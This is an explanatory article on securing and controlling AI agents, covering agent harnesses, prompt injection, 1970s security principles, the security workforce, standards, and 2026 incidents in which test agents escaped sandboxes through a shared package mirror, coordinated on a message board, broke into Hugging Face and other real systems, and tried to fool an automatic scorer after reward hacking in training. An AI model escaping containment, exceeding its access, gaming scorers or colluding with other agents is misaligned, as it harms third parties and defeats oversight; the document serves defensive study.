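# Cybersecurity and the control of AI agents

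## AI agents and the security ideas applied to them

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from misuse. For most of its history, the threat was a person or a program written by a person. AI agents fit neither description well. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act on computers as well as answer questions. It can edit files, run programs and use online services, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Organisations give agents real permissions because agents can do little without them. Security staff, whose job was mainly to keep intruders out, now also have to prevent the organisation's own agent from doing harm, even if it acts against its operators' wishes. Many of the ideas they use for this come from the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to let people it did not fully trust run programs on shared computers.

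### The agent loop

An AI agent combines a generative AI model with "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools, according to *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST. Engineers usually call the scaffolding the harness. A model by itself only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

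For example, a software company might run a coding agent in a container, a walled-off part of a server with its own files. A shell lets the agent run any command available in the container. A package mirror, an internal server with copies of public software libraries, lets it install what the code needs without a direct internet connection. A credential, here a secret token, lets it upload changes to the company's code repository. An engineer asks the agent to fix the invoicing tests, which have failed since Tuesday's update.

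Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the invoicing job, the steps are these:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may request, a description of the working folder and permissions, and the engineer's message.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool. The first request might be for the shell, with the command that runs the tests, a folder to run it in and a time limit.
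3. The harness carries out the request, perhaps after asking the engineer, and captures the output.
4. The harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model, which proposes the next action.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the engineer instead of requesting another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

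The harness is a natural place for a check because nothing happens to any file until it acts, but a check there is incomplete. A single request to run the tests, for example, starts a program that can open files and network connections without sending anything more through the harness. Only the operating system and the network can block those actions. The sandbox in Codex, as Bolin points out, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

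The prompt is a weak place to keep a rule. Text from a library's documentation ends up in the same prompt as the engineer's instructions, so an agent can wrongly treat that outside text as an instruction (prompt injection). When the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may leave out a line telling the agent never to touch the main version of the code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another widely used coding agent, warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way.

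### Three jobs that share a name

People use "AI security" for three different jobs, and someone who is good at one may know little about the others.

Many papers already study how to protect an agent when it is the victim of an outside attack. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 of them and sorts the attackers by their access. Some can only plant text or malicious software where the agent will come across it. Others can type into the agent's input, and the most powerful can alter its model or memory.

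Protecting everyone else from the agent means treating it as a possible source of harm to the company's other systems and other people's systems, rather than as the thing to protect. Using AI to defend networks is a separate case, in which the agent helps the defenders by reading logs or looking for flaws to repair.

NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. A case in which a company's own agent breaks into a supplier's server does not fit clearly into any of them. NIST's request for information comes closer to covering it, because it includes the risk from "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives. The request does not cover people who misuse agents for cyberattacks.

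The main subject here is protecting everyone else from the agent, which overlaps heavily with protecting the agent from outsiders. If the coding agent tries to send its token to an unknown server, it may be following an instruction that someone hid in a library's documentation, or it may be acting without any outside influence. The network traffic looks the same in both cases, and a rule that blocks connections to unknown servers stops both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, builds on this point. It aims to prevent prohibited actions whether they come from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. The overlap is not complete, however, because filters that search incoming text for malicious instructions are useless when the agent has received none.

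### Ideas from the 1970s

Companies and researchers who answered NIST's questions about agent security in early 2026 widely agreed that fundamental security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*). Much of the security vocabulary goes back to two documents from the 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms.

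Anderson began by defining which threats a system must withstand. Security engineers now call this a **threat model**, which states who or what might cause harm, with which abilities and access, and what needs protection. Defences in 1972 were mostly aimed at outsiders trying to get in. Anderson was more worried about the malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. He thought existing machines could securely run a service that only let users query a database, provided the machine did nothing else, but could not protect themselves once users could program freely. The coding agent poses this second, harder problem because its shell lets it program freely. Its threat model would list the company's source code, customer data and outside networks as things to protect, and the shell, the mirror and the token as the agent's access.

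Anderson's proposed defence was the **reference monitor**, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each party and a column for each thing it might use. For the coding agent it could look like this:

| | Invoicing repository | Other repositories | Package mirror | Internet |
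|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | read, change, approve | read | download | full |
| Coding agent | read, propose changes | none | download | none |
| Package mirror | none | none | (itself) | download |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a table. It must resist tampering, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder call the second requirement **complete mediation**: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were also suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Modern harnesses do something similar for convenience. Anthropic's documentation explains how a user can approve a trusted command in advance, such as the one that runs the tests, so that it runs without a permission prompt. But the coding agent can edit the tests, and the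 command may then do something that nobody approved.

The table also leaves the agent an indirect route to the internet. The agent has no access of its own, but it can send requests to the mirror, which does. Anderson described much the same weakness in a Honeywell system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system was in effect an extension of whichever user it was working for, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify. A mirror that will fetch whatever the agent asks for is an extension of the agent in the same sense. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least common mechanism*, which is to minimise whatever many users share and depend on, gives another reason to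 distrust the mirror, because several agents that can write to it can leave messages for each other there. Both problems occurred in one of the 2026 incidents, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

The **trusted computing base** is all the components that must work correctly for the policy to hold. For the coding agent, these are the operating system beneath the container, the table, and whatever enforces the table. The mirror is also included unless another component limits what it can fetch. Anderson called the software core of such a system the security kernel and wanted it small. Saltzer and Schroeder's practical reason for keeping it small was that errors that open an unwanted access path do not show up in normal use, so someone has to find them by inspection, line by line if necessary.

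**Least privilege** means that every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder). The agent's token should therefore give access only to the invoicing repository, let the agent propose changes but not approve them, and expire when the job ends. In practice, limits can be much looser, and an agent on an engineer's own machine may have the same access as the engineer. According to Anthropic's documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The same documentation notes that the harness can reverse file edits but not actions on remote systems. An overly broad token is therefore worse than an overly broad folder permission.

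A related principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to start from no access and list the exceptions. If the company leaves a legitimate server off a list of allowed destinations, the agent's work fails and somebody complains, but probably nobody notices if the company leaves a dangerous server off a list of forbidden ones.

A **sandbox** is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from other systems. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple early form, in which a hardware register holds the starting address and size of the memory a program may use. The processor checks every memory reference against the register, and only the supervisor program can change the register. The coding agent's container similarly restricts access to files, processes and network connections, but it relies on far more code. A container normally shares the kernel of the server's operating system, and the Linux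 kernel, with tens of millions of lines, is far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement.

**Defence in depth** means placing several protections in a row, on the assumption that some will fail. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) groups the layers for agents into training that makes the model harder to mislead, system-level limits such as sandboxes, and user-level measures such as approvals and audit logs. Adding layers improves protection only if they fail for different reasons. A popular layer is a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions, but *Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers got past both models together.

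### Why nobody can review a model like ordinary code

A reviewer of an ordinary program can find the line that deletes a file and read the condition that must hold before it runs. A model has no such line because training adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the outputs fit the examples and feedback, and whatever the model has learned about deleting files is spread across those numbers. Researchers can interpret parts of them, but nobody can use them to list everything the model will never do. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training a model "to never do X" gives a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. They give the hypothetical example of a monitor that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time. An agent goes through its loop many times, which gives the monitor many chances to fail. If an agent made 300 forbidden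 requests and each had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability of stopping them all would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. An attacker who can search for inputs that fool the monitor will do better than chance. Behaviour also varies without an attacker. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to NIST from Princeton, reports that the same agent frequently produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions.

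This is awkward for computer security, which relies on inspecting trusted components. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in many agents the model has become one of those components, because only its training or instructions keep it from taking a harmful action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes moving the model out of the trusted computing base and treating it as an operating system treats an unknown program, with rules enforced from outside the model.

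### Alignment and control

Alignment and control are two ways to keep the coding agent from doing harm. **Alignment** is work on the model that aims to keep the agent from attempting harm, and **control** is work on everything around the model that aims to make any attempt fail. Suppose the agent cannot fix the invoicing tests without code from a repository that it has no permission to read. A well-aligned agent stops and tells the engineer. A badly aligned agent tries its token on that repository anyway, but under good control the server refuses the request because the token covers only one repository.

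Controlling an agent does not require determining its intentions. Anderson took the same approach to people in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972). He preferred the term "malicious user" partly because it avoided futile arguments over motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk called for the same defence. *Systems Problem* likewise neither assumes nor rules out that a model is misaligned, and it does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the monitor blocks it before it runs. That is a sensible way to score a defence, but operators should not ignore the blocked attempt, because it may be their best evidence about the model.

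Neither approach replaces the other. A well-behaved model leaves less for the controls to prevent, and there is some harm they cannot prevent. If the coding agent introduces a subtle error into the invoicing code, it has used the right repository, the right token and an approved command, and no row of the table forbids it. Enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people wanted, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open problem. Control also depends on the agent being unable to compromise the trusted computing base. The researchers count the model as a potential attacker of that base, so every interface it can reach has to withstand hostile use, including routine ones like the package mirror.

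## Security professionals who moved into agent security

Few people know both how to secure a server and how to work out why a model tried to bypass that security. An organisation that wants to control its agents therefore needs people from several professions, which took up the subject at different times and for different reasons.

### Who came in, and why

Specialists in adversarial machine learning were the first to enter the field. They study how to make a model misbehave by tampering with its inputs or training data, and how to extract private information from it. In 2021 a group that included Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski, Katherine Lee and Dawn Song showed how to recover names and phone numbers from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model. Such attacks could do only modest harm while models just produced text, but could do more once companies gave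 models tools. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists Jagielski at Anthropic, Lee at OpenAI and Song on its steering committee.

Many systems security academics, who work on operating systems and access control, began studying agents around 2025. Christodorescu and colleagues published their foundations paper that year, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* followed in 2026. These researchers have the most expertise in enforcing rules from outside the model.

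Most application security and cloud engineers had no say in moving into agent security. Their employers adopted agents, and only some then asked them to make the agents safe. Ahmed AbuGharbia, an instructor at the training company SANS Institute, describes coding agents that developers use with or without approval, agents from software suppliers that can read a user's email and calendar, and agents that marketing or finance staff build for themselves. AbuGharbia warns that security teams unable to discuss how these agents work get bypassed. Even so, *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations* (Turner, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 650 chief information security officers in a survey for Splunk, a Cisco company, said they are now responsible for AI governance and risk.

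Incident responders joined in 2026 because agents had begun to cause incidents. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. OpenAI then confirmed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal evaluation, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI".) The agencies define a **control incident** as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions. Responders therefore have to find out whether anyone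 instructed the agent before they can classify the incident.

### What the workforce figures measure

None of the current figures counts the people who work on controlling agents. For the largest survey, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), ISC2, a membership body that sells certifications, questioned 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June 2025. Their teams most often lacked skills in AI (41 percent), followed by cloud security (36 percent). Only 27 percent of hiring managers were giving priority to AI skills. ISC2 also dropped its well-known estimate of the global shortage of security workers, because respondents had come to rank missing skills above missing people.

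SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey by SANS and its certification arm of 947 people, mostly security leaders and more than half of them in North America. Respondents had to choose between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff", and 60 percent chose the first. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in this result, but the much larger ISC2 survey had a similar finding. Among organisations that had added roles, 34 percent had filled a post for an AI or machine learning security specialist and 32 percent had filled one for an AI security engineer.

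There is less government data. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) from the research firms Ipsos and Perspective Economics. The report found that only 42 percent of respondents had given their staff any AI training, and that job advertisements for core security roles had fallen by a third in a year, to 32,370. Cisco and its partners in the AI Workforce Consortium found growth of 9.5 percent across the G7 economies, but for a later period, October 2025 to March 2026.

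The consortium's most quoted figure is that 28.5 percent of G7 security advertisements now list AI skills, twice the share of a year earlier. This is a poor measure of demand for agent security skills, because an "AI skill" may only mean using a model to sort alerts. Of the advertisements that mention agents, 55 percent list Python and 46 percent list prompt writing, but only 27 percent list AI red teaming and 24 percent list model governance and evaluation, the skills closest to control.

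Newcomers may also find it harder to enter the field. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports from the consortium's data that postings with senior titles grew by 65 percent and those with junior titles by 5.9 percent. Agents are taking over alert triage, the job in which many analysts learned to recognise an attack. There is also no agreed description of the new jobs. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault (*ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026) that a bank and a hospital still describe them very differently. ISC2 hopes to have hiring toolkits ready by spring 2027.

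### Skills that carry over and skills to learn

Most of the first month's work on the invoicing agent would be familiar to a security engineer:

- *Threat modelling* starts from the same list of things to protect and the same question of who can reach them.
- *Access design* determines what the agent's token opens and when it expires.
- *Detection engineering* is writing rules that raise an alarm, for example when the token appears at an unfamiliar repository. Such a rule works whoever holds the token.
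- *Incident response* covers revoking the token, preserving the logs and warning anyone affected.
- *Red teaming* is attacking one's own organisation, with permission, to find the weak points.

Insider-threat programmes, which watch people who already have legitimate access, are another obvious source of experience. *AI security*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that security professionals can learn the necessary AI much faster than AI specialists can learn security. The guide is meant to recruit security people, but it gives a good reason, which is that the habit of looking for how a system will fail takes years to form.

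Security professionals who move into agent security mostly need to learn about the model, including how training shapes its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the share of tests that pass, deleting a failing test can raise it as much as fixing the code. Researchers call this **reward hacking**, getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A responder who finds deleted tests and doesn't know about reward hacking will probably look for an intruder.

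Evaluation design is also unfamiliar. A penetration tester who gets in has proved that a flaw exists, and can usually repeat the attack after the repair to check that it fails. With an agent, one good run proves very little. If the coding agent stays inside its own repository in all 20 trial runs, its true violation rate could still be 14 percent, since an agent with that rate would produce 20 clean runs about one time in twenty. Lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs, and these only cover tasks like the ones in the trial. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can recognise a test and understate their abilities.

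Agent transcripts contain the prompts, the tool requests, the results and often the model's written reasoning. That reasoning can misstate why the agent acted, so readers have to check it against logs that the agent could not alter. Inexperienced readers tend to trust it. Employers have begun to advertise for AI forensics experts to do this work, but Cisco's consortium found only 197 such advertisements in the G7 in a year.

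Practitioners disagree about how much machine learning theory security engineers need. In InfoQ's *Security in the Machine Age*, a panel discussion, the consultant Vijay Dilwale says that they need not be machine learning experts but should break systems on purpose, for example by planting malicious documents where a model will retrieve them. Igor Maljkovic, a doctoral researcher in AI security at the University of Genova, says that engineers need a deep understanding of the mathematics to tell a limit of the architecture from a mistake in the implementation. Maljkovic's standard suits someone who designs evaluations at an AI developer. A company that rents its model cannot change the architecture, so it will learn more from the experiments Dilwale recommends.

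### A bank and an AI developer

A security engineer at a bank usually gets the model from a supplier and cannot retrain it, so they work on the tools, tokens and approvals around it. According to Cisco, someone has to determine what company data the agent's connections expose, which steps need a person's approval, and how much damage a mistaken action could do. Much of the job is arguing with colleagues who want the agent to have more access, and it is better to do this before they build anything that depends on that access.

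At an AI developer, the same engineer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The engineer must also contain unreleased models, sometimes in a deliberately riskier form. The OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion were running in a form that refused fewer hacking requests, so that the evaluation could measure their full ability. But the people who train the model work for the same company and can change it. 80,000 Hours reports high pay at the leading developers, but warns that colleagues in AI security may have little security experience, that feedback can be scarce, and that new models may soon make a piece of work obsolete.

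People in the two jobs also tend to mean different things by "AI security". Elham Arshad, another member of the InfoQ panel, starts with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, as most security courses do. 80,000 Hours starts with catastrophes, such as a hostile state stealing a model or an AI system disabling its own safeguards, and leaves aside "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools" as useful but much less neglected. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server but leaves the company's own data alone, a team that thinks only about the company's data may rate the event as minor. On the AI safety side, some leaders do not realise when their ideas repeat existing security work, according to 80,000 Hours.

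Employers have more reason to favour the data-protection meaning. In the SANS survey, 95 percent of organisations said that regulation affected their hiring, up from 40 percent a year earlier. The size of that rise is doubtful, but an increase is plausible. The rules they named most often were NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, with fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover; CMMC, which covers US defence contractors; and DORA, which covers EU finance. None of these rules was written with agents in mind, and the October practices for control incidents are voluntary. An escaped agent may also harm a different company, which gives the agent's owner less reason to pay for prevention. ISACA (2026), an association for professionals in auditing, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them and found that 56 percent did not know how fast they could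 shut down AI after a security incident.

### Are the fundamentals enough?

Many security professionals think that securing agents mainly requires applying established security practices properly. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. IBM figures from 2025, which Cisco cites, show that 97 percent of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked basic access controls for AI. Cisco advises organisations to finish the foundations, such as knowing what systems they have and fixing known flaws, before adding anything specific to AI. In a May 2026 survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work, ISC2 (2026) found that 62 percent did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational skills. This shows that those skills are still necessary, but not whether they are sufficient.

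AbuGharbia argues for a new discipline by analogy with cloud computing. In this account, cloud security became a speciality because organisations had moved to the cloud without learning how it worked, and the tools they bought and policies they wrote gave them no real control. Dilwale argues for one because security staff used to defend software that followed fixed logic and now have to defend systems that behave probabilistically. The US agencies take a middle position in their October practices. They build on existing cybersecurity frameworks but say that agents' autonomy and advanced hacking abilities raise "novel considerations".

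The cloud analogy supports both sides. Much of cloud security turned out to be access control and careful configuration, which were old ideas, but people who did not know the platform applied them badly. The same is likely to be true of agents as long as the failures come from missing access controls and unpatched flaws. The fundamentals help less when an agent does harm with permissions it needs for its job, or when someone has to judge from a few hundred runs whether a model can be trusted with more. The case for a new discipline is strong for those problems.

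### What the standards bodies have issued

A newly assembled team will find that most official guidance on agents is recent, voluntary or unfinished. In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which covers agents' identity, security and ability to work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The October practices come from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the same body renamed.

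NIST is also preparing "overlays", which are sets of controls selected from its security catalogue and adapted to a particular use. It has proposed overlays for single agents and groups of agents, but the draft it circulated in January 2026 was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and takes no actions. In that draft, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for a system of moderate importance, and the overlays add to those controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on a NIST blog, covers agent identity.

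OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a top ten list of security risks for agents, including prompt injection and excessive permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published design principles for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, publishes a matrix of security controls for AI systems in general.

| Body | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
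|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Practices for control incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026; voluntary |
| NIST | Taxonomy of attacks on agents | Draft of 9 November 2026; comments close on 18 December |
| NIST | Control overlays for agents | Proposed; none on the project's publication list in May 2026 |
| NIST | Tenets for agent identity | Blog post, 27 October 2026; not formal guidance |
| OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published December 2025; voluntary |
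| CoSAI | Principles for secure-by-design agentic systems | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix | Published July 2025; voluntary |

Of these documents, only the October practices focus on agents that cause harm without anyone instructing them to. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The engineer with the invoicing agent has better guidance on outside attackers than on harm the agent might cause on its own.

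### Dividing the work

Security staff should own the controls that have to work even if the model behaves badly, namely permissions, isolation, logs and the power to stop the agent. Alignment staff should own evaluations, other evidence about what the model tends to do, and any changes to its training. Security staff should share blocked requests with them as part of that evidence. A good evaluation result is not a reason to give the invoicing agent a token with broader permissions.

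Security and alignment staff both respond to an incident. Suppose an alarm shows that the agent has tried its token on the payroll repository. Security staff revoke the token, stop the container and save the transcript and logs. They then search everything the agent had read for a hidden instruction. Meanwhile, alignment staff run the same task many times in an isolated copy, with and without the outside text. If the attempts stop without the outside text, the likely cause is prompt injection, and the repair is mostly a security job. If they continue, the outside text was not necessary, and the model's trainers need to know. Both groups should agree before the agent starts work again, but one named person has to make the decision. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 18 percent of respondents reported ambiguous or missing ownership when an AI recommendation turned out to be wrong.

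Most companies have no alignment staff, so the model's supplier has to do the alignment half of the work. The company should decide in advance whom to call at the supplier and which transcripts it may send, since a transcript from an invoicing job, for example, will probably contain customers' data.

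## Agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed a series of attempts that mostly failed. All these attacks happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, so the agents had instructions to break into something, but not the systems they attacked. Testers often run these evaluations without the filters that block hacking requests in released products. The OpenAI case is the largest and best documented, and it began with agents whose work had nothing to do with hacking.

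### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trained and tested its models in sandboxes, most of which had no direct connection to the internet. Like the company with the invoicing agent, it provided a package mirror for installing software. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many agents shared one credential for it. OpenAI gives the following sequence in the technical report it published in August.

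On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the mirror, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, wrote a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The mirror became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The shared credential already let every agent leave files that the others could read, so they did not need a software flaw to do this.

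By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The activity went on for another month.

The next warnings came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. On 26 June agents working on these tasks gained administrator rights over the mirror. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

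Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the mirror and it went down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the mirror offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then set up a new mirror, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

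The repairs fixed one flaw, but the mirror still stood between the agents and the internet, and the agents still had the same reasons to attack it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although the staff who responded on 27 June had found it. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new mirror came online, agents reached the internet again.

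### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents soon built a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

The intrusion began on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker (a process that handles users' datasets) to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access.

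Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face could not identify the model. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and was about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

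On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and this confirmation connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model mainly responsible.

A week after its agents had finished, OpenAI learned what they had done from an alert about something else and from the victim's records. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

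### Why so many agents joined in

The tasks were one cause. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to work were more likely to end up on the board.

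An agent given a hard or impossible task could report the problem and stop instead of attacking a stranger, but OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that the models had learned not to stop. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its results with a hidden original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded this too.

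The main model behind the attack was an internal prototype trained for persistence and teamwork. Cheating and probing of the infrastructure became more common over training runs that contributed to this model. Some of its training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were available.

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on the internal prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

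OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate valid flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the generated flags would have passed. In their written reasoning,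 agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They justified it as useful to the group's research on cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. There was too much material for them to read, so they left most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the explanation.

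OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than these test agents. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks fell by more than 99 percent when OpenAI gave them the harness and standing instructions that customers get in Codex. OpenAI designed this measurement after the incident, and the figure does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too little at this scale, because 1 percent of 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found both the leaked credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

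### Open connections at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company. The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

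- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further in.
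- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

The 141,006 runs include those in which Claude could have obtained internet access but didn't, so six in 141,006 understates the failure rate among runs with actual access. The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August. They revealed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. A much wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

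In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the prompt had misled the models about their situation. It changed its view in September. For the September assessment, it restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

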